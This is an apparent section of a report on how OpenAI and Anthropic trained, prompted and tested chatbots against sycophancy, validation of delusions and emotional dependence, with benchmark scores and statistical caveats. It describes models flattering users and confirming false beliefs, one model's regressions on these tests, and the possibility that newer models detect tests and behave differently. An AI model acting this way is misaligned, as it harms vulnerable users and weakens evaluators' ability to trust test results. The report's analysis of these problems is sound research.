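The March update to the default model had a different aim. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats and less of the overly declarative phrasing that can interrupt a conversation, and that these changes directly reflected user feedback. Most users will probably welcome this, but a caveat that annoys a healthy person may be what someone in a manic state needs to hear. OpenAI had also seen in April 2025 that following user feedback too closely can go wrong. It did not say how the feedback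 entered training this time.

OpenAI built its rules for teenagers into the model itself with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used post-training to add new protections for under-18s, some of which cover emotional reliance. When a user is known or predicted to be under 18, the training is meant to stop the model from engaging in romantic role-play or presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager shows signs of needing more support, the model should encourage them to contact parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people. The product also has break reminders, content limits and parental tools.

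OpenAI ran its tests for under-18s with these protections in place and got better results than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance and five other subjects. The benefit to a particular teenager depends on ChatGPT recognising their age.

OpenAI's wording is looser for adults. OpenAI says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, but it describes new training on this only for teenagers. The October 2025 work presumably carried over to later models in some form, since emotional reliance became a standard safety test. OpenAI has not said whether it reused the same data or wrote new taxonomies.

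### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The largest gap in the public record is that OpenAI has not published its taxonomies, the guides that define desired and undesired behaviour. It has published only their purpose, a short description and a few sample replies, so outside clinicians cannot check where OpenAI draws the line between an unusual belief and a delusion, or between affection for a chatbot and harmful attachment. OpenAI notes that the public version of its Model Spec may not include every detail.

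OpenAI has also not said how many conversations or ideal replies went into the October update, how many of them were written by clinicians, or which languages they were in. It does not say how many of the 170 clinicians did each task, what instructions they were given, or whether their ratings were used as a reward signal in training.

OpenAI also has not published how much weight it gives each reward signal. The weights matter because a strong reward for pleasing the user can outweigh a penalty for sycophancy. OpenAI has not said whether it still uses the kind of thumbs-up data used in the April update, how much that data counts, or whether the graders that score its tests also guided training.

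OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the October update's components. Researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without the clinicians' replies, or with and without a reward based on the taxonomies, much as Yuan and colleagues did for safe completions. Without such a comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the clinicians' examples, the new rules or more training on difficult conversations changed the model's behavior. OpenAI also has not published how many people in distress the router misses or how many ordinary conversations it diverts.

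## What Anthropic, Google and other developers changed

Anthropic has disclosed little about how it trains Claude to handle delusions, but it publishes many of the instructions it gives Claude before a conversation. It has also described in some detail how it trained two models to be less sycophantic about people's relationships.

Anthropic offers several versions of Claude and has made different choices for different models. Haiku is the smallest, Sonnet is in the middle and Opus is larger. In 2026 the company added a more capable tier, whose models are called Mythos and Fable.

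### Reinforcement learning and the system prompt

In a post on users' well-being, written after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic says it shapes Claude's behaviour in sensitive conversations through reinforcement learning and the system prompt.

Anthropic uses two kinds of data to define which of Claude's replies reinforcement learning rewards. One is human preference data, which is feedback from people about how Claude should act. Anthropic generates the other from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should and should not do. Anthropic describes this method in a passage about suicide and self-harm. The method is general enough that it probably covers delusions too, but the company does not confirm this or say how much weight each kind of data has.

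Training on raters' preferences can teach a model to agree with users, while training on data built from a written description of good character can teach it to disagree when the user is wrong.

Anthropic's account of two models released within six weeks of each other in late 2025 shows that it deliberately adjusts how readily Claude contradicts users. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found in testing that this could feel excessive to users, and then reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Anthropic thinks this is why Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5 at changing course partway through older conversations, and it describes a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

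The system prompt affects fewer people than training does, because Anthropic applies its published prompts to the claude.ai website and mobile apps but not to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A companion app built on Claude would have whatever the model learned in training, but it would lack the prompt's instruction on psychosis unless its developer wrote a similar one.

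In its safety report on Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a prompt, in both single messages and longer conversations. This finding may not carry over to a user who asks for nothing harmful but wants Claude to confirm that he has been chosen for a mission.

### The instruction on mania and psychosis

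The dated prompts archived in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) place the instruction's introduction within a period of about ten weeks. The Opus 4 prompt of 22 May 2025 included instructions not to open a reply by praising the user's question and not to encourage self-destructive behaviour, but it did not mention mania or psychosis.

The version of 31 July covers cases where Claude notices signs that someone may unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation (a feeling of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings) or a loss of contact with reality. Claude should avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs and explain its concerns openly, without "sugar coating" them or treating the person like a child. It can suggest talking to a professional or someone the person trusts. Anthropic also told Claude to watch for growing detachment from reality in conversations that begin harmlessly.

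Anthropic therefore had this instruction in place about three months after the failed GPT-4o update and a week before OpenAI released GPT-5. The archive doesn't include a reason for the change.

The July version also contained several other new instructions that suit the kinds of spiral reported that year:

- Claude should examine theories critically, point out missing evidence, and not call a wrong theory true out of politeness.
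- It should separate literal claims from metaphors. This could help when a user's talk of hidden meanings slowly turns from a figure of speech into a belief.
- It should step out of a role-play if the user seems confused about what Claude is.
- It need not accept the conclusion of a philosophical argument against its principles just because it cannot find the flaw.

The first of these would apply to someone like Allan Brooks, with his supposed mathematical discovery, even if he showed no other sign of illness. Anthropic's *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) contains the same instructions, dated 5 August. (Its title is Italian because Anthropic translates its documentation pages, but the prompts on them are in English.)

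Anthropic later softened the wording. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) gives the version of 18 January 2026 and marks every change since 24 November 2025. The passage on psychosis has no marks, so Anthropic must have rewritten it by November. Anthropic kept the instruction to share concerns openly but removed the warning against sugar-coating. It also added an instruction not to treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. Without that instruction, a model watching for signs of psychosis could mistake a stubborn user for an ill one.

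The same prompt tells Claude to avoid reflective listening that amplifies negative feelings or experiences. In reflective listening, a therapist shows understanding by repeating back what a person has expressed. A chatbot that restates a frightened user's suspicions clearly and confidently could make them seem better founded.

The instruction to examine theories critically no longer appears in the Opus 4.5 prompt. Anthropic may have dropped it because training had made it unnecessary, or because it made Claude too critical of ordinary ideas. The archive does not include reasons for removals, so a shorter prompt does not show that Anthropic lowered its standards.

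By 1 September 2026, Anthropic had added a sentence to Claude's system prompt that closely matches OpenAI's rule on ungrounded beliefs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), Claude "can validate the person's emotions without validating false beliefs". The prompt also forbids Claude from making claims about anyone's mental state or naming a diagnosis the user has not disclosed.

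These rules are hard to combine with the instruction to act on signs of mania. Claude has to recognise the signs and raise its concerns without telling the user that he seems manic. It could perhaps mention a lack of sleep or sudden, risky plans, and suggest seeing a doctor. OpenAI's rulebook creates the same difficulty for its models.

Another instruction in the Fable 5.1 prompt tells Claude to avoid going back over the conversation or its own earlier behaviour when it becomes concerned about a user's mental health. Claude should instead raise its concerns kindly and change the direction of the conversation if necessary. A long self-criticism could overwhelm someone in distress or draw attention back to the delusion. But Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's past endorsements of a delusion were the strongest influence on its later ones. A user who has heard for hours that his theory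 is sound may need to be told plainly that the earlier praise was wrong, and this instruction makes that less likely.

The prompt dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) keeps the sentence on emotions and false beliefs. It also tells Claude to put a distressed person's well-being before their task, because a fluent and relevant reply can still do harm. OpenAI's example of the sleepless user who wants a flight to Iceland applies the same principle.

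### Dependence and long conversations

Anthropic's rules on dependence have changed more often than its rule on psychosis. The table covers seven of the published prompts and shows which instructions each one contains.

| Prompt | Signs of mania or psychosis | General rule against over-reliance | Rule on letting the user leave | Reminder for long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | No | No | No | No |
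| Opus 4, 31 July 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opus 4.5, 18 January 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6, 17 February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The Sonnet 4.6 prompt has a general rule that Claude should not foster over-reliance on itself or encourage the user to keep talking to it. Claude should never thank someone merely for reaching out, and should avoid repeating that it is willing to continue the conversation. Under this rule, Claude could not promise to be available whenever the user wants to talk, a promise that appears in one of OpenAI's sample replies. The prompt also tells Claude not to support a user's reluctance to seek professional help, even out of sympathy.

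Two months later, the Opus 4.7 prompt had only a narrower rule. If a user is ready to end the conversation, Claude should not ask them to stay or try to draw out another message. The rule does not cover a dependent user who doesn't want to leave.

The general rule seems to have returned with Fable 5 in June 2026 and disappeared again with Fable 5.1. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) had an OpenAI model summarise the differences between the two models' system prompts. The summary includes the removal of the rules against thanking users for reaching out and inviting them to continue. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into the newer model or decided that the rule made Claude cold.

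Anthropic may also have moved some rules to parts of the prompt that it does not publish. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from the published text, it described further instructions on memory, past chats and other tools. It also described rules for ending a conversation that are not in the published prompt, although a model's account of its own instructions can be wrong. The archive is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic told Claude than of what it left out.

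Claude reads the system prompt once, at the start of a conversation. After hundreds of messages, the user's theory and Claude's replies are more recent than those instructions and may take up far more text. Anthropic therefore adds a reminder to the end of a user's message in some long conversations. According to the Opus 4.5 prompt, the reminder helps Claude remember its instructions, and Claude should follow it where relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

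The change marks in the Opus 4.5 prompt show that Anthropic added this explanation between 24 November 2025 and 18 January 2026, although it may have used such reminders earlier. The published prompts do not include the reminder's text or the conversation length that triggers it. The method is suited to countering delusional spirals, but Anthropic has not published a test of whether the reminders help. Some users have complained about them.

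### What the outside experts advised on

Anthropic's named partners work on suicide prevention and child safety. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the helplines that appear in a banner on claude.ai. A small model called a classifier scans conversations and triggers the banner when it detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. Anthropic also worked with ThroughLine on how to respond to a crisis with empathy.

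Anthropic has partnered with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. Anthropic plans to use the advice in training, product design and testing, but the partnership covers only conversations about suicide. The company has also joined the Family Online Safety Institute, which promotes online safety for children and families. Anthropic requires users of claude.ai to be at least 18 and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

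None of these partners has a stated role in how Claude responds to delusions, mania or dependence. The in-house experts may well include clinicians, but Anthropic does not give their professions or number. OpenAI gives both for its clinicians, so outsiders know what kind of expertise it used, although this doesn't prove that its model behaves better.

### How people ask Claude for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published on 30 April 2026, is the company's most detailed account of turning a problem found in real conversations into training data.

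Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. It then used a classifier to find conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a conflict. Requests for facts or general opinions didn't count. The classifier identified 37,657 conversations in which people asked for guidance, about 6% of the 639,000.

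The researchers sorted these conversations into nine subjects, each by its main topic. Health and wellness made up 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Most of the rest were about personal development, law, parenting, ethics or spirituality.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the guidance conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

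Anthropic decided to work on relationships because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of those. That quarter equals 3% of all guidance conversations, or about a third of the 9% in which Claude was sycophantic.

In a common pattern, Claude agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to. Claude was supporting a belief in much the same way as in a delusional spiral, although a mistaken hope about a colleague is not a delusion.

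The figure for spirituality may be more relevant to delusions, since some grandiose beliefs are about a divine mission or access to hidden truths. However, most spiritual beliefs are not delusions, and it is harder to say how to reply to them frankly. Anthropic gives no examples of sycophancy in conversations about spirituality and did not create training data for them.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it.

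More frequent pushback by itself accounts for little of the 16-point gap between the sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships and the overall average. If pushback raises the rate by 9 percentage points, an extra 6 in every 100 users pushing back would add only about half a point. Pushback may have a stronger effect in arguments about a partner than elsewhere, or the main cause may be that Claude hears only one side. Anthropic also mentions the one-sided accounts but does not measure their effect separately.

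### Training on relationship advice

Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that tended to make Claude give way, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of detail that supported only the user's side. The company used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

For each artificial conversation, the model in training produced two replies. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well each followed Claude's constitution, the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Presumably the training made replies like the higher-graded one more likely. This is an example of the character-based data Anthropic mentioned in its earlier post.

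Unlike a user who presses a feedback button, the grader has no stake in the argument. But it is another copy of Claude, so it may miss the same problems as the model it is grading. The constitution has a similar role to OpenAI's taxonomies, and mistakes in it could likewise be passed on to the model. Anthropic does not say that outside clinicians or relationship counsellors helped make these data.

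To test the result, Anthropic used real conversations about personal guidance in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic gave the new model part of each one as though it had written the earlier replies itself. This method, called prefilling, is deliberately difficult because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already written.

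In this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also did better across the full range of personal guidance, even though the new training data covered only relationships.

Anthropic describes two conversations that show the difference. In one, a user asked whether their text messages sounded anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In the other, a user wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information. The second conversation is closer to the problem of grandiosity. Anthropic chose both examples,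 so they don't show how often the newer models respond this well.

### What else changed between the models

Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between generations of Claude and that it cannot tell how much the new data contributed. Opus 4.7 may also have had different general training and preference data, and it may have been better at following long conversations. Anthropic does not list the differences, and it had no otherwise identical model trained without the relationship data to compare with Opus 4.7.

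Opus 4.7 may have improved in other subjects because it learned a general habit from the relationship examples, such as recognizing when it has been given only one side. Developers cannot write training examples for every possible false belief, so that would be encouraging for work on delusions. But some unrelated change may instead have made the model less sycophantic about everything.

The choice of test conversations may have favoured the newer models. Anthropic selected conversations in which earlier versions had failed, so a new model with different weaknesses could do better on this set without being less sycophantic overall. The conversations also came from people who pressed the feedback button, and they may differ from other users.

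The 25% sycophancy rate came from ordinary relationship conversations, but the newer models' halved rate was measured in conversations that had already gone wrong, so it does not show that the ordinary rate fell to about 12%. Anthropic would have to repeat the original survey with the newer models to find out how much ordinary use had improved.

The survey used conversations from March and April, but the system prompt for Opus 4.7 is dated 16 April. The training must therefore have relied on only the earlier part of the sample or on earlier analysis by Anthropic.

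In the study, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, including from friends, relatives and professionals. The others may have had such support without mentioning it. The 22% figure relates to dependence, but the study did not measure dependence, delusions or mania. Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional. Anthropic cannot tell from a transcript whom a person would otherwise have asked, or whether Claude changed their mind, and suggests follow-up interviews to find out.

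### How the disclosures compare

Anthropic has compared Claude with other companies' leading models using Petri, its public tool for automated tests, and reported that its 4.5 models were the least sycophantic. These tests compare behaviour, so they cannot show whether a rival changed its training or only its system prompt. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's documents establish what Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Character.AI have changed in their own chatbots. The table therefore covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, though the other five companies may also have made changes.

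| Developer | Change | Expert input | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sycophancy score used as a reward signal for GPT-5 (August 2025) | None described | Automated scores and preliminary figures from live use |
| OpenAI | Taxonomies and post-training on psychosis, mania and emotional reliance (October 2025) | More than 170 clinicians | Automated tests, clinicians' ratings and estimates from live traffic |
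| Anthropic | System prompt instruction on signs of mania and psychosis (by 31 July 2025) | None described | None for this instruction alone |
| Anthropic | More pushback trained into Haiku 4.5, less into Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | In-house experts on sensitive conversations in general | Automated audits and transcript replays |
| Anthropic | Artificial relationship conversations used to train Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview (2026) | None described | Transcript replays, with half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 for Opus 4.7 |

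## Developers' own automated tests

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models on sycophancy, delusion and dependence by having a judge model classify replies as acceptable or not. These tests take little human labour, so the companies can repeat them with each release, and the results are the longest public record of whether the improvements of 2025 lasted.

### How OpenAI builds and grades its tests

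OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from real ChatGPT conversations, choosing difficult cases in which its existing models were not giving ideal replies. OpenAI added two sets when it described the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant. The mental health set covers conversations in which the user may be experiencing an isolated delusion, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance set covers unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it.

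The model under test writes the next reply in a fixed conversation, and a judge model checks the reply against OpenAI's policy on the subject. The score, not_unsafe, is the share of replies in which the judge finds no policy violations.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain undesired replies from past models. For instance, a new model might have to answer a user after an older model has praised their theory of physics for hours. To pass, the new model must stop supporting the theory, even though the earlier praise appears to be its own. The test is relevant to delusional spirals because Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own past endorsements had the largest influence on its later ones.

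The score measures only whether a reply avoids forbidden content. A vague reply that neither confirms nor questions the user's theory could pass, although a psychiatrist might consider it a missed opportunity.

### The October 2025 scores

OpenAI compared the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant with the 3 October update. The tests did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them on it later. The last column gives the drop in failures as a share of the August version's failures.

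| Test | August score | October score | August failures | October failures | Drop in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |

OpenAI tested 11 other categories, such as hate speech and personal data, and their scores changed much less. The largest gain was 12.5 percentage points, and the extremism score fell slightly. This pattern fits an update aimed at delusion and dependence better than one that made the model more cautious about everything.

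OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately hard conversations do not represent average traffic, so the figures don't mean that ChatGPT's bad replies fell by 90% or 95% in everyday use. OpenAI's overall claim for the October work is smaller, a 65–80% reduction in replies that fall short of what it wants.

About two weeks later, OpenAI published new scores for the same two versions. On emotional reliance, the August version now scored 0.688 instead of 0.507, and the October version scored 0.986. On mental health, the August version scored 0.251 and the October version scored 0.944. OpenAI had said the new tests might evolve, but it did not explain why the August version's emotional reliance score had risen by 18 percentage points. The relative improvement hardly changed, with about 93% fewer failures on mental health and 96% fewer on emotional reliance. The drop in failures is therefore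 better established than the August version's exact score.

### How choosing past failures exaggerates progress

A test built from an old model's failures makes the old model look worse than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a large pool of difficult prompts. The old model fails 90% of the time on 30% of them and 20% of the time on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 41%:

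0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The developer runs the old model once on every prompt and keeps only the prompts on which it failed. About 66% of these (0.27 ÷ 0.41) come from the group that the model finds hard. If the developer now runs the old model again on the kept prompts, it fails on 66% of them:

0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.66

Suppose a new model also fails on 41% of the whole pool, but its failures are unrelated to the old model's. The prompts chosen because the old model failed on them are then no harder than average for the new model, so it still fails on 41% of them. The developer sees the failure rate fall from 66% to 41%, although the new model is no safer.

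This effect could have inflated the October results, but it is unlikely to explain most of the change. If the new model fails on 7.4% of the kept prompts, as the October version did on mental health, and its faults are unrelated to the old model's, it also fails on 7.4% of the whole pool. The real drop, from 41% to 7.4%, is then 82%, compared with an apparent drop of 89% on the kept prompts. If the new model instead fails on the same prompts as the old one, but less often by the same proportion on each, the test doesn't exaggerate the drop.

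OpenAI does not say which earlier models' failures it used or how it chose among them. A comparison between two later models avoids this bias if neither model's failures were used to choose the prompts. But if a developer tries several versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, part of that score may be luck, and the next model may seem worse even if it is not.

### GPT-5.1 lost part of the gain

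In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored lower than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, falling from 0.944 to 0.883 on mental health and from 0.986 to 0.945 on emotional reliance. OpenAI called these slight regressions, but the failure rate more than doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The new model still scored much better than the August version on both tests.

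OpenAI describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than the earlier chat model. A friendlier style could encourage attachment, but OpenAI does not give this as the reason for the decline.

Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684 on mental health, up from 0.466 for GPT-5 Thinking, while its emotional reliance score slipped from 0.812 to 0.785. GPT-5 Thinking's mental health score is surprisingly low, because OpenAI had announced in September that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. GPT-5 Thinking did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant, which was current at the time and scored 0.251, but much worse than the version released in October. A model that reasons for longer therefore isn't automatically better at handling delusions. OpenAI's router could also choose the faster Instant model, so these scores don't prove that it sent distressed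 users to worse replies.

OpenAI also compared the new models with their predecessors in A/B tests with real users. The table gives the direction of each result.

| New model | Subject | Production Benchmarks | Live A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental health | Worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance | Worse | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Mental health | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
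| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |

The live results are in the opposite direction from the benchmarks in two of the four comparisons, including the only one in which OpenAI had high confidence. OpenAI says live results are uncertain because undesired replies of this kind are extremely rare and A/B tests are fairly small. For example, if a model gave 30 undesired replies per million and the test included 500,000 of its replies, the expected number would be 15, but chance could easily produce any number from about 8 to 22. A real improvement of 30% would therefore be hard to detect.

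The Production Benchmarks measure how a model responds when a conversation has already gone badly wrong, whereas a live test includes ordinary conversations and can detect changes in how people use the new model. Someone who finds a model warmer may confide in it more, which can't happen in a fixed conversation.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite the decline and said it would investigate further. It planned to use more precise measurements from live use to decide whether to add safeguards such as routing to safer models. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, but it evidently did not consider this decline serious enough.

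### GPT-5.2 and the limits of the fixed tests

The December results were better for most models. The table gives the scores from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 |

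OpenAI says that the GPT-5.2 models improved especially on mental health and emotional reliance. This is true of the reasoning model, but GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.007 lower on emotional reliance than GPT-5.1 Instant. That difference is small enough to be noise, so performance probably did not change between the two Instant models. GPT-5.2 Instant also scored below the 0.986 that GPT-5 Instant reached in October.

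In the same round of testing, OpenAI also checked low scores on a test of self-harm prompts with images and found that the judge model had marked acceptable replies as failures. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar mistake on hate speech, where the judge penalised translations that did not break the policy. OpenAI found these errors by investigating scores that looked too low. A judge that wrongly passed subtly validating replies would produce high scores, which give a developer less reason to investigate.

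### Simulated conversations replace fixed ones

GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 on mental health in the fixed test, leaving little room to show improvement. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI introduced what it calls dynamic evaluations, in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation with the model and responds to what it writes. The simulated users are realistic but try to draw out bad replies.

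Simulating the user lets OpenAI test how a spiral might begin, as well as whether a model can leave one that an older model started. If the model slightly encourages a simulated user's suspicions early on, the user can build on that encouragement later. In a fixed conversation, the user's later messages stay the same whatever the model would have written earlier.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the scoring also changed. The judge assesses only the final reply in the fixed tests but every reply in the simulated conversations, where the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with the policy. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.985 on both mental health and emotional reliance.

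The published score is per message, so it doesn't show how many conversations contain a bad reply. Suppose each conversation has 20 replies and each reply independently has a 98.5% chance of complying. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.985²⁰, or about 74%, so about one conversation in four would contain at least one violation. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real share could be much smaller. But even one clear confirmation of a delusion may be the reply that a deluded user remembers.

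Some models scored higher in the simulated conversations than in the fixed tests, although OpenAI calls the simulated conversations a more rigorous test. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684 on mental health and 0.785 on emotional reliance in the fixed tests, and 0.753 and 0.857 in the simulated conversations. One likely reason is that the score now includes easy replies from early in a conversation. The simulated conversations may also be easier to keep safe because they do not begin with bad replies from an older model.

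OpenAI published results for its fast models in March and again in May, in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The two sets of scores show how much results can change under the same model name.

| Model | Mental health, March | Mental health, May | Emotional reliance, March | Emotional reliance, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.992 |
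| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.999 | – | 0.963 |

Between March and May, GPT-5.2 Instant's failure rate on emotional reliance fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. OpenAI says that its tests vary somewhat and that it uses the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the version it first tested. Small differences between models are therefore hard to interpret, especially when they come from different safety reports.

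GPT-5.5 Instant's failure rate on emotional reliance in May was 3.7%, about seven times GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.5%, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI does not give the number of simulated conversations. If each model had 200 independent results, for example, these rates would mean about seven failures and one failure, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. The model may still have got worse, since a small test can miss a real decline.

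OpenAI also checked GPT-5.5 Instant in live experiments and saw no increase in undesirable replies on mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep investigating why its offline tests and live results differ.

Among the reasoning models, most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which scored 0.975 on mental health and 0.953 on emotional reliance. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 0.981 on both for GPT-5.5, slightly below GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi noted the lack of improvement and pointed out that these tests measure only whether the model violated a policy. By then most scores were close to the maximum, so the tests could detect a large decline but little further progress. A score of 1.000 means that the judge found no violation in that set of conversations, which is little evidence of how the model would respond to a user who behaves differently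 from the simulated ones.

### Estimates for ordinary traffic

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also tested how it might behave with typical users. It took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. Automated graders labelled the new replies, and OpenAI used these labels to estimate how often violations would occur across similar conversations.

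| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Estimated violations per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.9946% acceptable | 99.9973% acceptable | 54, then 27 |
| Emotional reliance | 99.9838% acceptable | 99.9904% acceptable | 162, then 96 |

These percentages are high mainly because most people ask ChatGPT about something else, so a score of 99.9973% across all traffic is compatible with frequent failures among the few people at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 100 messages in a million show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same rate applied here, the score's 27 violations per million would be equivalent to more than a quarter of the replies to such messages. This is only a rough illustration, because the two estimates come from different periods, models and detectors, and violations could also occur in other conversations.

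The method also cannot show how the conversation would have continued, because the model rewrites one reply and the real user never sees it. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to look for large increases in bad behaviour before a release.

When OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.5, it also compared GPT-5.4 Thinking's original replies with new replies from the same model to the same conversations. The violation rates should have been about equal, but in some cases they differed, and OpenAI acknowledged that its estimates sometimes contain significant biases. Differences of a few dozen violations per million between two models therefore deserve little weight.

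### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept the simulated mental health conversations in its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6 and used them again for the model's August update. In August, OpenAI said that it runs all safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting available to users. Most people use ChatGPT at this setting, so the results are more relevant to ordinary use, but they are harder to compare with earlier results for models that had more time to reason.

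In September, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began to report a "safe completion rate" for its Production Benchmarks, which measures how often both the model's reply and its actions comply with the safety policies. Actions matter more as assistants gain access to other services, since a model could write a cautious reply to a manic user and still book the flight he asked for.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. It warns that scores from earlier safety reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, judge models, data and tests change over time. GPT-6 Astra's results therefore cannot be compared directly with the 0.926 that GPT-5 Instant scored in October 2025. The fairest comparisons are between models that OpenAI tested together and listed in the same table.

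OpenAI's tests for users under 18 use some of the hardest examples from real traffic and apply stricter standards than its tests for adults. GPT-6 Astra improved on six subjects, including emotional reliance, but its largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests. This matters because a model could avoid violations by treating every unusual idea as a symptom. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse such requests or to add excessive or judgemental caveats. The published comparison covers sensitive topics in general, so it does not show whether the model treats an eccentric but healthy user appropriately.

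Newer models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI discusses this as a limitation of its tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within what it is authorised to do. The same problem could affect the simulated mental health conversations, because a model might reply more carefully to a simulated user whose distress seems artificial than it would to a real person.

### Anthropic's behavioural audits

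Anthropic has tested its models with simulated users since at least 2025. In its post on users' well-being, Anthropic describes an automated behavioural audit in which one Claude model, the auditor, acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. For example, the auditor might play a user who becomes steadily more certain that strangers are sending him coded messages. Another model, the judge, then reads the full transcript and grades the tested model's behaviour. People check some of the judge's verdicts.

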